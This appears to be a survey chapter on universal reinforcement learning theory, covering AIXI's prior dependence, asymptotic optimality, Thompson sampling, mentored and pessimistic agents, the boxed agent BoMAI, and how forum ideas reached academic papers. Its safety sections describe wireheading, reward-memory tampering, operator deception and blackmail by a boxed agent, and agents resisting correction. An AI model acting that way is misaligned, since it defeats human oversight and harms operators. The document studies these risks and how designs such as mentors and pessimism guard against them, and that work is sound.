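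Leike and Hutter also built an indifference prior for an agent with a fixed lifetime of $m$ steps. Every program on the altered machine begins with $m$ bits that determine which of the agent's actions to flip. All patterns of flips have the same weight, so no action has a predictable effect. Every policy is therefore optimal.

### Optimality without a fixed prior

AIXI's top score on Legg's measure of intelligence depends on its having the same prior as the test. With a dogmatic prior built around a terrible policy, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. Its score can also collapse if the test's prior changes while its own stays the same. For example, the test could put 99.9% of its weight on a world where AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, and a policy that starts with any other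 action scores at least 0.999. Under another test prior, the policy of doing nothing comes within $\varepsilon$ of the top score.

Pareto optimality doesn't depend on a prior, but every policy, however foolish, is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. Leike and Hutter prove this by contradiction. Suppose another policy dominated $\pi$, doing at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. The two policies must act differently after some history. Some computable environment reproduces that history, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes $\pi$'s next action and 0 forever if it doesn't. The policy $\pi$ does better there, so the other policy doesn't dominate it. This environment is computable even if $\pi$ is not, because its program has to store only a finite history and one action.

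Hutter wrote in his 2005 book that he expected AIXI to be universally optimal. Leike replied that every remaining optimality result for AIXI is either trivial or subjective, and that AIXI is a theory of intelligence relative to a prior.

### Whether a natural prior would exclude the bad cases

Nobody has managed to say what makes a universal machine natural. Markus Müller tried to weight universal machines by how easily they simulate one another, but no stable set of weights exists. This weakens the objection that nobody would choose a dogmatic prior and that a natural machine would not produce one. Leike agreed that the machines in his proofs are unnatural and hoped that they would guide a search for better ones.

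Another idea is to require that the chosen machine and some reference machine can each simulate the other with a short translation program. Leike pointed out that this only moves the problem to the choice of reference machine. His upper bounds on the translation lengths for his bad machines also suggest that the rule might exclude the indifference prior but allow a dogmatic prior for a simple policy. In one direction, the dogmatic prior needs at most $\lceil-\log_2\varepsilon\rceil$ bits, which is ten bits for $\varepsilon=0.001$. In the other, the length depends mainly on the lengths of the descriptions of the reference machine and $\pi$, and "do nothing" has a short description. The indifference prior needs up to $m$ bits, or 1,000 for a lifetime of 1,000 steps.

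Restricting the class of environments works better than adjusting the weights. Hutter proved that a Bayesian agent learns to act optimally, whatever its prior, if it considers only ergodic Markov decision processes and looks further ahead as it ages. But assuming ergodicity excludes traps, so the result does not solve the problem of exploring when they exist.

Even with a natural prior, AIXI would have a milder form of the same fault. Laurent Orseau proved that no Bayesian agent of this kind is asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments, whatever its prior. In the world he used for the proof, one action gives a reward of 1/2 at every step, while exploring means a long stretch with almost no reward. The agent eventually settles for 1/2 and stops exploring. Another world behaves identically up to that point and then changes so that exploring leads to a higher reward.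 In that second world, the agent never discovers the change and falls short of the best policy by 1/2 from then on.

### Kinds of asymptotic optimality

Asymptotic optimality was the one standard that Leike found to be achievable, not trivial and independent of the prior. It concerns the gap

$$\Delta_t=V^{*}_{\mu}(h_t)-V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_t)$$

between the best possible value in the true environment $\mu$ and the value of the agent's policy $\pi$, both measured from the history $h_t$ that the agent has actually reached. Researchers distinguish several versions by how the gap has to vanish.

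| Kind | What must tend to 0 | Known results for all computable environments |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | $\Delta_t$, with probability 1 | No deterministic policy achieves it |
| In mean | The expected value of $\Delta_t$ | Thompson sampling achieves it |
| In probability | The chance that $\Delta_t$ exceeds any fixed amount | Equivalent to "in mean", because values are bounded |
| Weak | The average of $\Delta_1,\dots,\Delta_t$, with probability 1 | BayesExp achieves it if the agent's horizon grows more slowly than its age |

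The strong kind implies the others. Suppose an agent knows which of two levers is better but pulls the worse one at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It makes ten mistakes in the first 1,000 steps and only ten more by step one million, so its average gap tends to 0 and it is weakly optimal. But with ordinary discounting, the gap at each mistake never shrinks below a fixed size, so the agent is neither strongly optimal nor optimal in mean. An agent that is optimal in mean may keep making bad mistakes forever, provided their probability tends to 0.

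An asymptotically optimal agent can never permanently stop exploring, since the environment might change after it stops. It also has to explore for long stretches. The effective horizon is the number of steps that contain all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the discounted future. With a discount factor of 0.99 and $\varepsilon=0.01$, that is 459 steps. A reward at the end of a path that long still matters to the agent, but occasional random actions will almost never lead it there. Leike mentions the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player must get past several obstacles to reach a key before earning any points. DeepMind's deep Q-network, which explored with random actions, scored nothing.

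At each decision, Lattimore's BayesExp calculates the most information it can expect to gain by exploring. If this exceeds a threshold, which falls towards 0 over time, it explores for a whole effective horizon before deciding again. Otherwise, it takes one step as AIXI would.

### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933 for choosing between two treatments under uncertainty, needs no separate exploration phase. In Leike's version, the agent draws an environment at random, according to the weight it currently gives each one, and follows the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon. It updates the weights as it acts, then draws again.

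In the lever example, the agent draws the optimistic hypothesis with probability 1/11 each time. The chance that it pulls the right lever within 50 draws is $1-(10/11)^{50}$, or about 99%, whereas AIXI with the same weights would never pull it. If that lever does give a reward of 1 per step, one pull refutes the pessimistic hypothesis and the agent more than triples its reward per step.

Leike explained why this works in general by dividing the possible environments into three groups. In the first group, the best policy for each environment is also nearly optimal in the true one, so the agent does well when it draws from this group. Environments in the second group predict more reward than the true environment can give. When the agent draws one, it gets less reward than predicted, and that hypothesis loses weight. Environments in the third group predict too little reward. A hypothesis from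 this group may keep its weight when the agent acts on it, because its predictions can be correct for the policy the agent follows. But whenever the agent draws from the first group, it gets more reward than the third group's hypotheses predict, which counts against them. The true environment always keeps some weight, so the agent keeps drawing from the first group.

This reasoning is fairly easy to turn into a proof for deterministic environments. In random ones, a good policy can do badly by chance, so Leike's proof instead shows that the predictions of the individual hypotheses come to agree along the agent's own policy, then bounds how far the value of a sampled policy can be from the optimal value. The theorem holds for any countable class of environments that contains the true one, and for any discount function that the framework allows. An earlier proof by Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun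 required a finite class and strong extra assumptions.

Meeting the guarantee can mean losing a lot of reward. Suppose 100 bandits (slot machines with several arms) are equally likely, and in all of them the first arm gives a reward of 0.99. One of the other 100 arms, different in each bandit, gives 1, and the rest give nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, the Bayesian agent keeps choosing the first arm and loses 1 unit over 100 steps. Thompson sampling never tries the first arm, because it isn't the best in any single bandit. It has to test about half of the others before it finds the best one, and loses about 50 units.

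### Regret when the agent can recover

Regret compares the agent with the best policy from the very first step, so it counts everything lost in a trap. Leike found a condition under which asymptotic optimality also keeps regret low. An environment is recoverable if

$$\sup_{\pi}\Big|\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}_{\mu}\big[V^*_{\mu}(h_t)\big]-\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}\big[V^*_{\mu}(h_t)\big]\Big|\to 0 .$$

The first term is the value available at step $t$ to an agent that has followed the best policy $\pi^*$ all along. The second is the value available to an agent that has followed some other policy $\pi$, possibly the worst one, and switches to $\pi^*$ at step $t$. In a recoverable environment, the difference between the two terms approaches zero as $t$ grows.

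Whether the loss from a mistake disappears as the agent ages depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose a pit takes 50 steps to climb out of, with a reward of 0 inside and 1 outside. With a constant discount factor of 0.99, an agent that falls in loses $1-0.99^{50}$, or about 39%, of the remaining value at any age, so this environment is not recoverable. Leike also considered a discount function, $e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$, whose horizon lengthens with age. Under it, the same fall loses about 22% at step 10,000 and 2.5% at step one million. The fractional loss from a trap is the same at any age, because the agent never gets out.

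Leike proved that if an environment is recoverable, an agent that is asymptotically optimal in mean has sublinear regret, meaning that its average regret per step tends to 0. The result requires a discount function that stays positive, never increases, and has a horizon that grows more slowly than the agent's age. Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean, so it has sublinear regret under these conditions. Weakly communicating environments with finitely many states are recoverable if the horizon keeps growing, even if the agent can't see which state it is in. The theorem gives no rate, so a designer can't use it to predict how long the agent will take to learn.

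### Knowledge-seeking agents

The bursts of exploration in BayesExp come from a knowledge-seeking agent, the type that Ring and Orseau had recommended as a basis for general AI. Such an agent ignores reward and values only what it learns. The three main versions differ in how they measure learning.

| Agent | Utility of a history $h$ |
|---|---|
| Square | $-\xi(h)$ |
| Shannon | $-\log\xi(h)$ |
| Kullback–Leibler | The fall in the entropy, or uncertainty, of the agent's weights over hypotheses |

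The Square and Shannon agents seek percepts that they consider improbable. In a deterministic world this amounts to seeking knowledge, because only ignorance can make a percept surprising, but random percepts can remain surprising when there is nothing left to learn. Suppose a screen shows one of 16 symbols at random at every step. The Shannon agent gains $\log_2 16=4$ bits of surprise per step for as long as it watches. Exploring a corridor would show which of two equally likely maps is right, but this offers only 1 bit, once. If all its hypotheses predict the symbols equally well, the Kullback–Leibler agent gains nothing from the screen and explores the corridor instead.

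A pure knowledge-seeking agent can learn what would happen if it acted differently, which AIXI in general can't. Thompson sampling explores more narrowly, because it takes only actions that are best under some hypothesis. But a pure knowledge-seeking agent has no reason to avoid an action that destroys something of value, as long as it can keep learning afterwards.

### The AIXIjs experiments

*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) compared these agents using AIXIjs, a browser program Aslanides had written for his master's thesis. The agent starts in the top left corner of a ten-by-ten grid maze and observes only which of the four adjacent tiles are walls. It loses 1 point for walking over an empty tile and 10 for bumping into a wall. The dispenser gives 100 points three times out of four, so an agent standing on it gains 75 points per step on average.

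Each agent had one of two models. In the simpler model, the agent knows the maze's layout and is unsure only where the dispenser is, which gives 100 hypotheses. The richer model treats every tile separately, so the agent must also learn the layout and how many dispensers there are. Listing every possible maze would be impractical, since even a six-by-six grid with two kinds of tile has about 70 billion. The researchers averaged 50 runs for each setting, with a discount factor of 0.99. The agents planned six steps ahead by sampling 600 possible futures.

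AIXI effectively stopped exploring after about 150 steps with either model. In a larger maze with several dispensers, it explored widely but settled for a poor dispenser and never found the best one, much as Orseau's theorem would suggest. Aslanides and colleagues reported that AIXI did significantly better with the richer model because it had more reason to explore. A year earlier, however, the thesis had reported lower average reward with that model, so it remains unclear which model works better.

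The Kullback–Leibler agent explored more than the other two knowledge-seekers, and the gap was wide with the richer model. In one run it found the dispenser early, ignored it, and had discovered more than 90% of the maze by step 440. With the simpler model, the Square and Shannon agents stayed at the dispenser once they had found it. Points did not count toward their goals, but the dispenser's random payouts were the only unpredictable thing left. In the thesis, both agents earned significantly more reward than AIXI, which was designed to maximize reward, and Aslanides had no good explanation for this.

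Thompson sampling did worse than AIXI, despite its better guarantee. Each hypothesis places the dispenser on one tile, so the agent draws a hypothesis, walks to that tile and waits. It keeps waiting until its planning horizon runs out, even though three steps on the right tile would go unrewarded less than 2% of the time. If the tile is more than six steps away, the agent can't plan a route to it. The agent didn't find the dispenser within the first 50 steps in any of the thesis's 50 runs. The gap narrowed when both agents had 100 milliseconds per action and planned ten steps ahead, because planning with one hypothesis takes less computation than planning with all of them. Thompson sampling still beat Q-learning with random exploration.

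Leike's theorem concerns the limit and requires the agent to commit itself for an effective horizon, so these results don't contradict it. With this discount factor, that horizon would be hundreds of steps, and the program used six. The results do show that an asymptotic guarantee may give little information about the first few hundred steps.

The thesis also contains the wireheading demonstration, in which the agent stops searching once a tile that maximises all its percepts is within six steps. After reaching the tile, it has no reason to prefer one action over another. The tile is a trap from the designer's point of view, because the agent will never do its job again. But the tile is the best place in the maze according to the agent's own value function, so no improvement in exploration would prevent the wireheading, and more thorough exploration would only lead the agent to the tile sooner.

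### Optimal inside a trap

Asymptotic optimality ignores any finite number of steps, so an agent can behave arbitrarily badly for the first billion and still qualify. In a recoverable environment this may only be wasteful, but where there are traps, an agent can permanently lose reward and still meet the definition. Suppose the pessimistic hypothesis about the right lever is true. The Thompson sampler will almost certainly pull that lever within 50 draws and then get 0 forever instead of 0.3. From that point the best policy also gets 0, so the gap $\Delta_t$ is 0 and the agent is behaving optimally.

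Asymptotic optimality measures the gap between the agent's value and the optimal value from the history the agent has reached. Leike pointed out that an asymptotically optimal agent therefore has no incentive to avoid traps, and even has to investigate them in case one contains a hidden treasure. He credited Toby Ord with the dilemma that, in environments that don't allow recovery, the agent either ends up in a trap or fails to be asymptotically optimal. Leike and Hutter had already noted that BayesExp must take exploratory actions that it considers very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. Cohen, Catt and Hutter later developed the point into a theorem about agents that end up incapacitated.

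An agent can satisfy the definition without being reckless early on. It can postpone a dangerous experiment for a very long time, and with a sensible prior it usually will. But it must eventually run the experiment, and the guarantee gives its owners no control over when that happens.

AIXI's failure to be asymptotically optimal is therefore not necessarily a defect for safety. The belief that makes it lose 0.7 per step when the right lever is harmless also protects it when the lever is deadly. A designer could even use the dogmatic construction deliberately, with a trusted policy as $\pi$. The agent would then follow that policy for as long as it expected more than $\varepsilon$ from it, but it would never learn to do better and might abandon the policy just when things were going badly. To improve without testing every lever itself, an agent needs information from someone who already knows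 which ones are deadly. This is the idea behind agents that leave exploration to a human mentor.

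## Exploration under a human mentor

The mentor that explores on an agent's behalf may be a person or an existing program that people trust. Michael Cohen, a researcher at the University of Oxford, developed much of the theory of mentored agents with Hutter and others.

Cohen listed Oxford as his affiliation on all the papers from these years, while Hutter and Catt listed ANU. An Australian Research Council grant supported the three papers from 2020. One experiment was mainly Catt's work, so it can be credited to ANU. The theory is best treated as joint work, since affiliations don't show where each idea originated.

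### The incapacitation theorem

The case for a mentor begins with a negative result in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020), which studies agents that are asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. Its one assumption about the true environment, called No Heaven, is that the agent's value never gets arbitrarily close to the maximum of 1, although single rewards of 1 may still occur forever.

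Under this assumption, any event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. An event is accessible if the agent keeps returning to some recognisable kind of situation from which a fixed plan of limited length would cause the event with at least some fixed probability. The proof shows that the agent keeps trying every such plan:

1. Suppose the agent tries a plan $n$ times in a recurring kind of situation and then never again.
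2. Imagine a second environment that matches the true one until the agent tries the plan once more, and then pays a reward of 1 forever.
3. The agent never makes that attempt, so it sees the same percepts and behaves the same way in both environments.
4. In the second environment, the best policy has a value of 1 each time the situation recurs, while the agent's value stays below 1. The gap never closes, so the agent isn't asymptotically optimal there.

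This covers one-step plans, and the proof extends it to longer plans one step at a time. If a plan has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, the agent has about a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and about a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000.

An agent escapes destruction only if destruction becomes inaccessible to it, and Cohen and colleagues call an agent in that state "incapacitated". They argue that a person or an autopilot with no way to destroy itself must have lost much of its ordinary ability, and note that even a pen gives a patient in a mental hospital that capacity. They accept that the term doesn't suit a chess program, which never had the ability to destroy itself. It also seems wrong for an agent that has made itself invulnerable. The theorem doesn't distinguish this agent from one locked in a padded room, and it doesn't establish how long either outcome will take.

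A slightly weaker version of the theorem applies to agents that are optimal only on average. It requires the dangerous opportunity to recur with positive frequency. Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq, an exploring agent that the same three researchers published in 2019, all try everything even when the No Heaven assumption fails. One of the researchers recalled wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, but he never tested it and so never ruled out that he was missing something wonderful.

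### Letting the mentor explore

The same paper describes an agent named Mentee, which hands control to a human mentor when it expects to learn a lot from watching. Mentee starts with finite uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and the probability that it hands over control therefore falls to zero. In the long run, Mentee's value is at least as high as the mentor's.

Catt's experiment used a ten-by-ten grid where each tile held a trap with probability 0.2. An agent that entered a trap got a reward of −30 at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward on average than Thompson sampling, BayesExp, Inq and the mentor, and it handed control to the mentor in about 7% of steps.

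Like asymptotic optimality, this guarantee still holds if Mentee enters a trap. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that only the exploration is safe, because Mentee may still destroy itself by generalising badly when it acts on its own.

Vanessa Kosoy had earlier proved a regret bound for a mentored agent in worlds with finitely many visible states. Her agent takes an action only if it has seen the mentor take it in the same state. In AIXI's setting, the whole history matters and no history occurs twice, so this rule would never let the agent act.

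### The pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, addressed the actions that the agent chooses itself. Their agent plans for the worst case among the world-models it finds credible. A number $\beta$ between 0 and 1 sets how pessimistic it is. At each step, it does the following:

1. It ranks its world-models by their current weight and takes them from the top until their combined weight exceeds $\beta$. Call this set $\mathcal M^\beta$.
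2. It scores each policy by its value in the worst of these models and finds the best score, $Y=\max_\pi\min_{\nu\in\mathcal M^\beta}V^\pi_\nu(h)$.
3. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their weights, and computes the value $X$ of following that mentor in that world.
4. It draws a random positive number $Z$. If $X>Y+Z$, or if $Y=0$, it lets the mentor choose the action. Otherwise, it follows its own worst-case plan.

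Suppose the left lever gives 0.3 per step. The agent assigns weight 0.96 to a model in which the right lever gives 1 per step, and 0.04 to a model in which one pull of the right lever ends all reward. AIXI would pull right, since the expected value of doing so is 0.96 per step. The pessimistic agent with $\beta=0.95$ would too, because the first model's weight alone exceeds that threshold. With $\beta=0.97$, the agent must also include the second model. Pulling right is then worth 0 in the worst case, so $Y=0.3$ and the agent's own plan is to pull left.

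Whether the agent asks for help depends on what it expects the mentor to do. Suppose it gives equal weight to a mentor who always pulls left and one who always pulls right. With probability $0.5\times0.96=0.48$, it draws the right-pulling mentor and the harmless world, which makes $X=1$. If $Z$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2, $Z$ is below the difference of 0.7 with probability 0.35. The agent therefore asks with probability $0.48\times0.35$, or about 17% per step.

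If the mentor pulls right and gets a reward of 1, this refutes the deadly model, and the agent pulls right by itself from then on. If the mentor pulls left, the agent learns that asking brings only 0.3 and stops asking. It doesn't take the mentor's choice as a sign of danger, because it updates its beliefs about the mentor and the world separately. The deadly model keeps its weight of 0.04, and only the high $\beta$ stops the agent from pulling right.

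### The guarantee about unprecedented events

The main safety theorem concerns any event $E$ that a program of limited complexity can recognise from the history and the latest action. If $E$ has never happened, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't be the one to cause it. The designers don't have to know how to describe $E$. Let $\mu$ be the true environment, and let $\mu_E$ be a copy of it in which all reward stops once $E$ happens. The probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time by its own choice is at least

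$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)},$$

where $w(\mu_E)$ is the prior weight of the copy.

Until $E$ happens, $\mu$ and $\mu_E$ make the same predictions, so Bayes' rule doesn't change the ratio of their weights. The weight of a true model can fall by chance, but the probability that it ever drops to a hundredth of its starting value is at most 1%. The weight of $\mu_E$ therefore probably stays above $1-\beta$ forever, and a model with that much weight must be in $\mathcal M^\beta$. Any plan that causes $E$ at once then has a worst-case value of 0. The agent picks a plan with a positive worst-case value, or lets the mentor choose if no such plan exists.

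The copy $\mu_E$ closely resembles the punishing environment in Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior. That environment needed most of the prior's weight to paralyse AIXI, but a pessimistic agent responds to $\mu_E$ even at a tiny weight.

If $w(\mu_E)$ is one in a million, keeping the risk to 1% requires $\beta=0.99999999$. Cohen and Hutter reply that the mentor could control the agent for a while first, which would raise the weight of the true model before the agent acts alone. This helps, but the ratio of $w(\mu_E)$ to the true model's weight stays the same however long the training lasts. Under a simplicity prior, that ratio is about one in a million for an event that takes 20 extra bits to describe. For any fixed $\beta$, the guarantee is therefore strong for events with short descriptions, but it doesn't limit the risk of events whose $w(\mu_E)$ is below $1-\beta$.

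### Mentors, computation and lost performance

A fallible mentor weakens both results. The theorem on unprecedented events exempts the mentor's own actions, so once the mentor has caused a disaster, the theorem no longer covers it. And the agent's guaranteed performance is only as good as the mentor's. Cohen and colleagues answer that the mentor doesn't need to be an expert, only to avoid the disaster in question. They add that a mentor may avoid a complicated and dangerous sequence of actions just because it would never occur to them, even if they couldn't recognise the danger when watching someone else. That is a good argument for letting the mentor choose actions instead of vetoing them, but it is less convincing when the agent has brought about a situation the mentor has never seen.

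The theorem covers good events as well as bad ones, so a pessimistic agent would also hesitate to be the first to cure a disease. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent's value at least approaches the mentor's, again starting from the agent's current situation, and that the agent asks for help less and less often. They expect it to do better than a human mentor, since people often miss patterns that their own observations make 99% certain. But an agent with $\beta=0.99999999$ can rely only on patterns that are far more certain than that, so this argument is weakest at the high values of $\beta$ that give the strongest safety guarantee.

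Cohen and Hutter also suggested, informally, that pessimism discourages wireheading. An agent may be unsure whether its reward comes from a keyboard or from the satisfaction of the person typing. Seizing the keyboard has a low value under the second hypothesis, and a pessimistic agent acts on the lower value. They didn't consider the matter settled, and said that the spirit of pessimism required taking the worrying argument more seriously than the reassuring one.

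No computer can run the agent with a realistic set of models. Its designers hope that approximations will keep its properties, and expect any progress in approximate Bayesian reasoning to help. But the theorem doesn't cover approximations, and an approximation that drops unlikely models to save time could easily drop $\mu_E$.

### The boxed myopic agent

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, by Cohen, Badri Vellambi of the University of Cincinnati and Hutter, instead leaves the agent free to plan as well as it can but limits what it can gain. The agent, BoMAI (boxed myopic artificial intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and rewards. BoMAI acts in episodes with a fixed number of steps and maximizes only the reward in the current episode. If the operator presses the button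 to open the door, the door opens only after the computer has assigned a reward of 0 to all the episode's remaining steps.

At the start of an episode, BoMAI plans with the single most probable world-model. A mentor, separate from the operator, sometimes takes over for a whole episode, with a probability proportional to how much BoMAI expects to learn. As with Mentee, this probability falls to zero, and BoMAI's reward eventually at least matches the mentor's.

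The safety argument uses a causal influence diagram. BoMAI's text can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can leave only after the episode ends:

$$\text{action}\to\text{operator}\to\text{outside world}\to\text{rewards in later episodes}.$$

By then, the rewards for the current episode are fixed. No path runs from the action through the outside world to a reward that BoMAI is maximising, so it has nothing to gain from power outside the room. (MONA later applied a similar short-sightedness to language models.)

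The diagram describes the real situation, but BoMAI acts on its own model of it. Its rewards are stored in computer memory, which someone could alter later. One model might equate reward with what the operator types, and another with what the memory eventually contains. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both models fit the data perfectly. Under the second model, BoMAI might try to trick the operator into starting an outside process that eventually rewrites the memory. Cohen and his co-authors concluded that a reassuring causal diagram doesn't guarantee that the agent will behave safely.

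### Whether the simplest accurate model is benign

BoMAI's prior is designed to favour the harmless model. Each world-model is a program that predicts observations and rewards during an episode using a memory of fixed size $\ell$. Between episodes, it has unlimited memory but can't output anything. The prior multiplies a model's weight by a factor $b<1$ for each unit of $\ell$, so with $b=0.01$, three extra units reduce the weight by a factor of a million.

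A program can model the true environment well under this restriction because nothing outside can affect the room while the door is shut. It can pause its simulation of the outside world during the episode and bring it up to date afterwards. A program that makes the current reward depend on later events outside must simulate those events during the episode, when memory is restricted.

A world-model is benign if its rewards match some feature of the real world that doesn't depend on outside events caused by the current episode's actions. The theorem uses the Space Requirements Assumption, under which a non-benign model needs more memory than the true model if it predicts the results of BoMAI's actual behaviour accurately enough. Given this assumption, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only benign models approaches 1 as $b$ approaches 0.

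Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, extended the penalty to a program's internal states, where it could otherwise store information without being penalized. They also looked for evidence that larger worlds take more memory. For each of ten simulated tasks on a public leaderboard of learning programs, they took the smallest neural network that scored above the median. The network had a layer of 20 units for a task with two state variables, and layers of 400 and 1,600 units for two tasks with 24 variables. These results support the idea, but people had chosen the network sizes partly for convenience. Cohen and colleagues presented the exercise as preliminary and proposed comparing a world with a larger one that contains it.

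The assumption could be false even if larger worlds take more memory to model. The true model has to be right about every possible sequence of actions, including how the operator would react to any text, while a rival model has to be accurate only about the actions BoMAI actually takes. The rival could model reactions to unused texts crudely and use the memory saved to model the outside world. The assumption rules this out, but the papers give only an intuitive argument for it.

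Even an agent with a benign model may mislead the operator, because it is rewarded for convincing answers whether or not they are correct. Cohen and his co-authors think people can fix this by trial and error. The operators could ask in the next episode for the best argument against a proposal, or have two agents debate each other in the room. They worry more about blackmail, since BoMAI could threaten to cause damage outside the room unless it gets reward. They reply that BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. That works if the operator realises what is happening, but they acknowledge that an operator might carry out BoMAI's plans unknowingly.

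The theorem also covers only long-run behavior. For the earlier period, the papers argue informally that BoMAI will learn early on that an open door means no more reward, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans.

### Imitation and trusted policies

A designer who mainly wants safety could have the agent imitate a trusted person instead of pursuing reward. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) studied this approach in environments that never reset, where one mistake can change everything that follows. Earlier theorems had assumed that the learner could restart in an identical environment.

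Their imitator keeps a set of credible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. It asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability. Suppose one model gives left and right probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives each 0.5. The imitator goes left with probability 0.5, goes right with probability 0.3, and asks with probability 0.2. If any credible model assigns zero probability to going right, the imitator never goes right by itself.

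If the true demonstrator is among the credible models, the imitator is at most $1+\theta$ times as likely as the demonstrator to take any given action, where $\theta$ is the imitator's probability of asking. In the example, this limit is 1.2 times. Cohen and colleagues proved that $\theta$ tends to zero, and that an event that would be very unlikely under the demonstrator has a bounded probability under the imitator.

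In a small test, the imitator chose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency, who would leave if its recommendations clearly departed from their tastes. It started with about half a million models of the human agent. Clients made requests in roughly three-eighths of the 32,768 steps, and the imitator asked for help with about 4% of those requests, an average of 487 times. No client left in any of 20 runs. However, those initial models included the true demonstrator, which no designer could ensure for a real person.

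The pessimistic agent stays close to its mentor in a looser sense. Cohen and Hutter proved that, with enough pessimism, it probably never takes an action the mentor would never take, provided a program of limited complexity can identify such actions. Its overall behaviour can still be quite different from the mentor's. In their example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, worth 1, and tails, worth 0.5. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time at any level of pessimism, so a statistician could eventually tell the two apart, even though the mentor might have made each individual choice.

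In 2024 Cohen and Hutter, with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, applied this line of thought to language models. Developers often train a model on rewards while penalising it for departing from an earlier version that only predicts human text. They argued that this penalty becomes unreliable for a very capable agent, because in an unfamiliar situation a good Bayesian predictor of people has to leave some probability for simple behaviour that no person would show. If it gives that behaviour a probability of one in a thousand, the penalty is only about 10 bits, which a large enough reward can outweigh. They proposed replacing the earlier version with a cautious imitator that asks for help when it is unsure what the person it imitates would do.

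## How forum questions became academic papers

Vanessa Kosoy, whose regret bound preceded Cohen's mentored agents, developed her approach publicly on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a technical discussion site that MIRI set up. (Its posts later moved to the Alignment Forum.) Tom Everitt also posted there, and other members of Hutter's group read LessWrong or went to workshops that MIRI supported. For some papers, the group more or less took questions from forums and added proofs, but other ideas came from older academic work, and a few went from the papers to the forums.

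An acknowledgement is the best evidence that a paper's idea came from a forum, because the authors report it themselves. A citation shows that they knew the earlier work, though they may have found it after having the idea. If someone wrote both forum posts and papers, the idea could have moved in either direction. An earlier forum post shows only that somebody had the idea first, which is weak evidence of influence if other people were asking the same question elsewhere.

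### Early debates about AIXI

People began discussing AIXI's faults soon after it was introduced. In February 2003, on a mailing list for AGI researchers, Yudkowsky argued that AIXItl would do badly in a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. A person facing their own copy could reason that both would choose alike, but AIXItl has no way to represent an opponent that reasons as it does. Members of Hutter's group later worked on closely related problems, but they presented one of these as a question from game theory. The thread therefore shows that Yudkowsky saw the difficulty early, but doesn't establish that he influenced their work.

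Wireheading also has academic origins. In their 2017 paper on corrupted rewards, Everitt and colleagues cite page 239 of Hutter's 2005 book for what they call reward hacking, so Hutter had raised the problem about a decade before his students took it up. For the formal models, they cite a conference paper by Ring and Orseau.

The forums may have had more influence through Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). In *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, Burden (2023) writes that online communities and research centres formed in the 2000s, and that much of the period's thinking about AI risk took place in them. In that account, Bostrom's book collected these ideas and brought them to a much wider audience. Everitt and Hutter open their 2016 paper on value reinforcement learning with Bostrom's case for giving superintelligent agents robust goals. A question from a forum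 could therefore have reached researchers in Canberra through the book, and their paper would not have cited the forum.

### The MIRIx workshops

The clearest case is the 2016 paper on self-modification. Everitt and colleagues write that it "grew out of a MIRIx workshop", and they thank David Johnston and Samuel Rathmanner, who took part but were not authors. In his thesis, Leike thanks MIRI for enabling him to run such workshops. Everitt and colleagues credit him only with reading a draft of the self-modification paper, so he may not have attended the workshop where it began.

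Leike also thanks four fellow students for encouraging him to read more of LessWrong and Slate Star Codex, a blog popular with LessWrong's readers. Two of them, Daniel Filan and Mayank Daswani, co-wrote the self-modification paper. Some of the people at the workshop therefore already knew the forum literature, and MIRI gave them a chance to work on it together. MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's centre at Oxford, also supported Leike's travel.

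The workshop's influence on the mathematics is harder to establish. In the paper, Everitt and colleagues start from an argument Omohundro made at a 2008 conference, and their model resembles earlier ones by Orseau, Ring and Hibbard. They cite MIRI's work mainly when discussing what can go wrong with a realistic agent, the kind that protects its current goal. They cite a paper by MIRI researchers and Armstrong for the danger that such an agent will resist correction, and a MIRI report by Nate Soares for the danger that it will stop itself from learning.

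### From expected evidence to expected ethics

One principle went from a blog post to a theorem in two steps. Yudkowsky's 2007 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, later moved to LessWrong, described the conservation of expected evidence, a consequence of probability theory. Before a test, the belief a rational person expects to hold afterward, on average, must equal their present belief. Someone who expects the result to make them more confident should already be more confident.

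In 2015, Armstrong extended this from facts to values, describing agents that avoid asking a moral question or phrase it to get a different answer. Starting such an agent with no values wouldn't help, because it would have no motive to learn any. Armstrong presented the work at an academic workshop, and Everitt and Hutter cite his equation as the source of the principle behind their consistency constraint. They illustrate the principle with a person checking a fridge for milk, and add in a footnote that the deluded version of this person opens the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of their eyes.

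The citation makes this a firm case, though Everitt and Hutter tightened the principle on the way by applying it to each state separately.

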